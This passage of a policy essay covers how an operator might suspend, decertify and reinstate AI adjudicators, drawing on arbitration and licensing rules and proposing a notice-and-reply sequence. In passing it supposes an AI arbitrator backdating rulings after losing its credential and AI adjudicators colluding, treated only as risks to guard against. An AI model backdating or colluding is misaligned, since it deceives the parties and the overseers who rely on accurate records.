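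A mistaken removal can hurt the parties too. Legal Newsline's *American Arbitration Association sued after removing arbitrator from case* reports that a consumer law firm alleges the association removed the arbitrator from the firm's case in 2021 at the other side's request, without giving reasons. According to the suit, a replacement ruled for the other side after a six-month delay. If that is true, the firm needed an explanation at least as much as the arbitrator did.

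### What existing rules require

Regulators wrote the existing rules for people and institutions, but the rules deal with the same problem of withdrawing permission to decide cases.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take complaints about content moderation to certified dispute bodies, whose decisions are not binding. Article 21, reproduced in Prighter's *Out-of-court dispute settlement*, lets a national regulator certify a body for up to five years. The regulator must revoke the certificate if an investigation finds that the body no longer meets the conditions, which include independence, expertise and fair procedures. None of the conditions sets a minimum level of accuracy.

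The power to revoke a certificate has apparently not been used yet. The European Commission has to publish revocations as well as certifications, and in April 2026 its list, *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, named nine certified bodies and no revoked ones. The oldest certificate dated from July 2024. Some countries have added detail to the EU rule. In Romania, for example, the regulator ANCOM set out in a 2024 decision when it may end or revoke a certificate.

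California certifies programmes that arbitrate disputes over car warranties. Under the *Decertification* section of the California Code of Regulations, the state must tell a failing programme which changes would let it keep its certificate. The programme can request a hearing within 30 days. If it does not, it loses the certificate 180 days after the notice, unless the state finds after a public hearing that the programme has made the changes.

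The US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service keeps a roster of private labour arbitrators. Under its *Arbitration Services* (2019) rule, nobody has a right to stay on the roster. A review board investigates before recommending a removal, and the arbitrator then has 60 days to respond. The agency can also suspend an arbitrator for up to 180 days. The agency's interim rule, *Requests for Arbitration Panels* (2026), changed how parties obtain arbitrators but did not change this procedure.

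Under the No Surprises Act, certified private entities settle payment disputes between US health insurers and medical providers. Patients, providers and insurers can petition to revoke an entity's certification, according to the Department of Labor's *Surprise billing part II information collection documents attachment 8*. CMS's *Submit a petition to revoke the certification of a current IDR entity* lists grounds including fraud, financial weakness and failure to cooperate with an audit. The table gives the time limits from the original 2021 rule. A Federal Register notice from August 2026 shows that the government has since amended that rule.

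Section 558(c) of Title 5 of the US Code applies to many kinds of licence from federal agencies, and EU Regulation 2019/1020 applies to authorities that police the safety of many kinds of product. The AI Act extends the regulation's safeguards to measures against risky AI systems.

| Rule | Main grounds | Chance to reply or repair | Decision and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU dispute bodies | No longer meets the conditions | Before revocation, with no set period | National regulator; Article 21 provides no appeal |
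| California warranty arbitration | Not in substantial compliance | 30 days to request a hearing; up to 180 days to make changes | State certification programme; the section provides no appeal |
| US labour arbitrators | Breach of rules or ethics, or a justified complaint | 60 days after the board's recommendation | Agency director, whose decision is final within the agency |
| No Surprises Act (2021 rule) | Fraud, financial weakness, audit failures or unfitness | 10 business days to answer a petition | Federal departments; 30 business days to appeal |
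| US federal licences | Depends on the licence | Written notice and a chance to comply, except in wilful or urgent cases | Agency, then the courts |
| EU product rules | Breach of product rules or a risk | At least 10 working days, except in urgent cases | National authority, which must give reasons and explain how to appeal |

California's list of required changes would suit an AI adjudicator with a fault that its supplier can fix, but the 180-day timetable would be too long. An adjudicator with 1,000 cases a year decides about 490 in that time, so an error rate of 10% instead of 5% would mean about 25 extra errors.

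The labour roster allows quick suspension, but the removal decision is less independent than it looks, because the board's members serve at the director's pleasure and the director can start a removal without the board. The 60-day reply period applies only to the board's recommendations, not to removals the director starts.

The EU product rules combine speed and fairness better. In an emergency, an authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review what it did.

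### FINRA removes three arbitrators and takes them back

FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms, runs the country's largest securities arbitration forum. In May 2011, three of its arbitrators ordered Merrill Lynch to pay about $520,000 to a family of investors. During the hearing, Merrill Lynch's lawyer had accused them of bias over how they questioned a witness, and then complained to FINRA.

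According to *The Report of the Independent Review of FINRA's Dispute Resolution Services* (Gerold, 2022), a deputy regional director then listened to the recordings three times. She called the arbitrators' behaviour egregious but recommended counselling and monitoring. Two days later, senior managers decided to remove the arbitrators, and the chairs of two oversight bodies also signed the form. The arbitrators asked for a meeting that November but never got one. In July 2012, after Bloomberg published an article about the case, senior managers listened to the recordings themselves and reinstated all three.

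The complaint may have had some basis despite the reinstatement, because two staff members who had heard the recordings supported some form of discipline. But FINRA could have found out in June 2011 that people disagreed about the recordings. An early reply from the arbitrators and a decision by people who have examined the evidence are much better safeguards than several signatures on a form.

The staff Gerold interviewed denied that the award had influenced the removal, and Gerold believed them. The arbitrators' removal letters had said only that FINRA no longer listed them as active, which made it easy to suspect that they had been removed for ruling against a large firm.

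### The case for removal at will

A private operator can reasonably argue that it should be free to drop any supplier. Companies often change software suppliers without holding hearings. If removal is slow and expensive, the operator may keep mediocre adjudicators and refuse to try new ones, and parties will get worse decisions. A supplier can also delay its removal by asking for one more test. The constitutional right to due process generally binds only government, so a private US operator owes the supplier little beyond what their contract requires.

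This argument works best when the operator answers to both sides of a dispute. If one side brings most of the business, the operator has a reason to remove adjudicators that rule against that side.

Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor, experienced something similar at the National Arbitration Forum, a company that handled much of the US credit card industry's arbitration. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Bartholet*, Bartholet (2008) told a Senate committee that she had decided 18 of 19 cases for a credit card company and dismissed the other. In March 2004, she awarded a consumer $48,000 against the company. After four more cases that were already assigned, she decided none of the company's next 11. The company had her removed from seven and withdrew the other four in a way that let it refile them.

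The forum's rules let each side remove one arbitrator without showing cause, but only the company appeared often enough to make good use of this. In the first three cases, the forum falsely told the parties that Bartholet had a scheduling conflict. A truthful letter would have given consumers a reason to ask questions.

Minnesota's attorney general sued the forum in 2009, alleging that it had hidden financial ties to debt collectors. Less than a week later, the forum agreed to stop arbitrating consumer debts, according to MPR News' *'Neutral' credit dispute arbitrator to cease operations* (2009).

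A similar argument is now under way at FINRA over removals from individual cases rather than from the whole roster. Nelson Mullins' *FINRA grants removal of arbitrators based on adverse awards in related matters* reports that the brokerage firm Stifel got two potential arbitrators removed from a case because they had awarded substantial damages against the firm in related cases. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, objected in January 2026. Its *Improper Application of FINRA Rule 12407(a)* (2026) argues that such removals give firms an extra veto and teach arbitrators not to award damages. Customers can seldom get arbitrators removed this way because they often cannot find out the details of past cases.

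PIABA's members have an obvious interest in keeping these arbitrators. The firms' worry has some basis, because an arbitrator who has already disbelieved a broker may find it hard to start afresh. But PIABA cites a Tennessee appeals court that upheld an award in 2014 even though two of the arbitrators had sat on panels that ruled against the same firm in similar cases. The court considered the claim of bias speculative.

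The firms' worry is weaker for a frozen model, which retains no memory of the broker. If it rules against the same company twice, it probably read both files the same way. A company that can get the model removed after the first ruling could therefore change the result of the second case.

An operator can reduce this risk by promising to remove adjudicators only for stated reasons and by publishing every removal. Outsiders could then look for a pattern. Suppose the service removes five of its 40 adjudicators in a year, and all five are among the ten that rule for customers most often. If the removals had nothing to do with the rulings, the chance of this would be about one in 2,600. The audit results would show whether those five had made too many errors in customers' favour.

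The promise also has to cover renewals. Otherwise, an operator with one-year certificates could wait a few months and let an unwelcome adjudicator's certificate expire. Section 558(c) has a useful rule for this. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old licence remains valid until the agency decides.

### How much process a supplier needs

When the US government takes something away from a person, courts use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedures it must follow. They consider the importance of what the person may lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost.

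George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that a chance to respond in writing was enough at that stage, because the decision rested mostly on medical reports. Eldridge could have a full hearing later and would receive back payments if he won. The two sides had cited reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted, and the court gave these figures little weight.

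The test does not bind a private operator, but it is a good guide to what the contract should say. A supplier's interest is mostly financial, so it is less pressing than a disabled person's income. The evidence against an adjudicator consists of files and test results, which people can examine without a court hearing. A written reply should therefore usually be enough.

The risk of suspending an adjudicator by mistake is larger than it seems. Under the escalating responses described earlier, the operator suspends an adjudicator when reviewers find 22 errors in 300 decisions. If the reviewers are as imperfect as those in the earlier examples, an adjudicator with a true error rate of 5% would have about a 40% chance of being suspended.

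A second blind reading of the decisions that reviewers marked wrong would remove most of these false alarms. If the operator removed an adjudicator only after the second reviewers had confirmed at least 15 errors, the chance of losing a sound one would fall to about 7%. The operator would still catch about 88% of adjudicators with a 10% error rate. Raising the original threshold from 22 to 28 would protect sound adjudicators about as well, but the operator would then catch only 80% of the poor ones. These figures assume that the two sets of reviewers make mistakes independently. At $200 per file, rereading 22 decisions costs $4,400, which is substantial but probably much less than a full hearing with lawyers and expert witnesses.

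The operator's strongest interest is protecting people with new cases, and a suspension does that before anyone has settled the facts. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in a horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could rely on the test to suspend him before a hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards.

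A mistaken suspension is also easier to remedy for a supplier than for most people. At 1,000 cases a year and $10 per decision, a 60-day suspension costs the supplier about $1,640, which the operator can repay if it turns out to be wrong. Harm to the supplier's reputation is harder to repair, so the announcement should state that the operator has not yet reached a conclusion.

### A model sequence

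The design sketch, *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)*, requires notice, an opportunity to respond and a governance decision, but it sets no deadlines and does not specify what the notice must contain. An operator could use the following sequence:

1. If there is a serious risk, such as tampering, invented evidence or strong signs of bias, the operator suspends the adjudicator immediately. Where possible, it suspends it only for the affected kind of dispute. If the risk is smaller, the adjudicator keeps working.
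2. Within five days, the operator sends the supplier a notice. It identifies the exact version and includes the disputed decisions, the reviewers' reasons, the way the operator selected the files, the statistical method, and any changes that would let the adjudicator stay.
3. The supplier has 30 days to reply. It can rerun the tests on the same version and request a second blind reading of decisions it thinks were right.
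4. Within 60 days of the notice, a panel that is independent of the operator's sales staff and its large customers decides whether to keep, restrict or remove the adjudicator.
5. The operator publishes the panel's reasons, including the dates between which the fault may have affected decisions.
6. The supplier can return with a corrected version once that version has passed a new admission test.

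If the operator did not suspend the adjudicator at the start, the adjudicator would decide about 160 cases during the 60 days. With an error rate of 10% instead of 5%, it would make about eight extra errors, a third as many as under California's timetable.

The notice must contain enough data for the supplier to challenge the result. Audit files include private information about the parties, so the operator should remove names and let the supplier see the rest in confidence. The operator can either give secret test disputes to an independent expert chosen by the supplier, or give them to the supplier and stop using them in tests.

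Rerunning the tests also helps when the supplier is wrong. If the supplier's own run produces the same mistakes, there is less to argue about. If it does not, the two sides may have used different versions or settings, and they need to check this before the panel decides.

Independence is the hardest step for a small service. The governing body in the design sketch both certifies and decertifies adjudicators, so it may be reluctant to admit it certified a bad one. An outside panel avoids this conflict but costs money. Suppliers and consumer groups could each choose one panel member, and those two could choose a third.

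The waiting period before a return should depend on why the operator removed the adjudicator. A labour arbitrator has to wait two years before applying for reinstatement, which may be sensible for a person who broke ethical rules. But a supplier might fix the error that made a model misread a deadline in a day, and keeping the corrected model out for two years would protect nobody. A long exclusion makes more sense if the supplier lied about which version it was running. The new version would probably be identified correctly, but the operator would still have to trust the same supplier.

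### Whether past decisions stand

Removing a human arbitrator usually doesn't affect their earlier awards. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service has no power to set aside decisions by arbitrators on its roster. Merrill Lynch cited the removal of the three FINRA arbitrators when it asked a federal court to overturn their award, but the court refused in October 2012 because it considered the allegations of bias too speculative.

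Stone applies the same principle to AI adjudicators under the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol. A ruling's validity depends on whether the arbitrator had authority when it signed the ruling, so a later revocation has no effect on it. Businesses can therefore rely on a payment without having to keep checking the arbitrator's status for years afterwards.

The rule depends on knowing when the arbitrator signed. An arbitrator that has lost its credential could backdate a ruling, so Stone suggests having at least three of five independent timekeepers confirm the time. The draft's verification code checks the credential's start and end dates, but not whether the registry revoked it in between. It could therefore accept a ruling signed after a revocation, although the draft does allow for attaching proof of the credential's status.

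A ruling by a certified AI panel can still be wrong. Under Stone's protocol, a party has only 12 hours to appeal such a ruling, and the appeal is final. If someone discovers a week later that the panel's models cannot read delivery dates, the losing parties have no obvious remedy. The record can already handle corrections, because a later valid ruling replaces an earlier one without deleting it, but the protocol would need a new rule that allows a later ruling when someone discovers a fault.

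The design sketch provides for more review of past decisions. If somebody has compromised a model, the operator halts the system, flags every decision made during the compromise and reviews the affected ones. If the model has been systematically biased, the operator also compensates the affected parties "if feasible". The sketch does not specify how to identify the affected decisions or who pays.

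The law on public officials offers a compromise. Under the de facto officer doctrine, the acts of someone who appears to hold an office remain valid even if the appointment turns out to be defective. Without this doctrine, one faulty appointment could undo thousands of licences, judgments and sales that people had relied on.

A person who objects in time can sometimes overcome the doctrine. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), staff at the US securities regulator had appointed the judge who heard the case against Raymond Lucia, although the Constitution required a higher-level appointment. The Supreme Court gave Lucia a new hearing without requiring him to show that the original decision was wrong. It required a different judge because somebody who has already decided a case cannot be expected to approach it as if it were new.

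The same approach could work when an AI adjudicator lacked authority, for example because its certificate had expired. Its decisions would stand unless a party had objected promptly, in which case another adjudicator would decide the case again. But a party cannot object to a problem it has no way of knowing about, so if a supplier secretly ran an uncertified version, the time to object should start when the operator tells the parties.

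A fault in the model's judgment needs a different response, because an adjudicator with a valid certificate can still get cases wrong. The useful test is whether the fault could have changed the outcome. Suppose ten adjudicators built on the same model misread delivery deadlines for six months. They decided 5,000 cases in that time, of which 600 depended on a deadline. Running a corrected version on those 600 would cost at most $6,000 at the sketch's prices. If it reached a different outcome in 90, human reviewers could read those for $18,000. Having them read all 5,000 would cost $1 million.

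If the model normally changes 3% of its outcomes between runs, about 18 of the 600 would change even without the fault, so a different outcome should lead to a review, not an automatic reversal. The operator should also have people review a random sample of the other 4,400 decisions, in case the fault affected some of those too. The period under review has to begin when the faulty version entered service, which may be months before anyone noticed the fault.

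The operator should start these reviews itself, because many of the people affected would never apply for one, in the same way that many never appeal. Massachusetts faced a much more serious version of this problem after a state chemist, Annie Dookhan, admitted to falsifying drug tests. In 2017, the state's highest court refused to throw out every affected conviction at once, but required prosecutors to identify the cases they wanted to keep, and they dropped more than 21,000.

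Reopening a case is easier to justify when it takes nothing from anyone else. If an insurer's model wrongly refused an operation, the insurer can approve it or pay for it now. But if a model wrongly awarded $300 to a customer two years ago, the customer may have spent the money in good faith. For small sums, the operator could let the winner keep the money and compensate the loser from a fund that suppliers contribute to.

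The fund has to be set up before anything goes wrong. In 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau permanently banned Ejudicate, an online arbitration platform, from handling disputes over consumer financial products. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB bans private dispute resolution platform Ejudicate* (2024), the platform had started cases against students who had never agreed to use it. The bureau fined Ejudicate $1 because the company could not pay more.

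The service also needs to put the right to reopen cases in its contract with the parties. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a party generally has only three months to ask a court to set aside an award. Most losing parties would therefore be too late to go to court if the operator discovered a fault six months after the award. A fixed time limit on reopening, perhaps two years, would give winners some certainty.

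A faulty model's old decisions can also mislead adjudicators that do not share the fault, because adjudicators consult earlier rulings in both Stone's protocol and the design sketch. The operator should remove the doubtful decisions from the database of precedents immediately and restore those that pass the review.

### Several adjudicators on one faulty model

If ten of the 40 adjudicators use the same underlying model, a fault in one is a reason to check the other nine. They may not share it, because each supplier may have added its own instructions, documents and tools. For example, if the fault is miscalculating delivery deadlines, an adjudicator that calculates them with a separate program might not have it.

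The operator can quickly find out which adjudicators have the fault by testing for it directly. Suppose it gives each adjudicator 30 disputes that depend on a delivery deadline. An adjudicator that gets at least 10% of such disputes wrong has at most a 4% chance of deciding all 30 correctly. At $10 per dispute, testing all 40 adjudicators costs $12,000. It makes sense to include the 30 adjudicators that use other models, since they may have the same fault.

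Until the results arrive, the operator should stop all ten adjudicators from deciding disputes about deadlines. Suspending them completely would cost much more. They would normally decide about 1,640 cases over 60 days, and having humans decide those at $200 each would cost about $330,000. If only 12% of the cases depend on a deadline, humans would need to decide about 200, for $40,000. The other 30 adjudicators could take some of those 200 cases if they passed the test.

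Each supplier needs its own notice and chance to reply, but the panel doesn't have to decide the same question ten times. It can hold one proceeding on whether the underlying model has the fault and then consider separately whether each adjudicator avoids it. The company that built the model should be able to take part, but not to delay the suspension. It may know what caused the fault, and a finding against it could affect its business with many other services.

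Past decisions are harder to review when a panel made them. If three AI adjudicators decided a case by majority vote, the operator can discard the faulty model's votes and recount. A unanimous decision with one faulty vote stands because two sound votes still support it. If the faulty vote was part of a two-to-one majority, the remaining votes are tied, and another adjudicator should decide. If two of the three adjudicators used the faulty model, only one sound vote remains, which is not a majority of the panel the parties agreed to.

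The operator can limit the damage beforehand by recording the underlying model in every certificate and capping the share of cases that any one model may decide. Stone also recommends using a variety of model providers, though as a defence against collusion. A cap may force the operator to use some less accurate adjudicators. Without one, suppliers will probably converge on whichever model scores best, and the operator may find a serious fault in a model that decides too many cases to be suspended. The design sketch's plan for a shortage of human adjudicators is triage, emergency recruitment and a narrower range of cases. These measures would be slow to arrange during a crisis, so the operator needs to know in advance who could take over and which disputes could wait.
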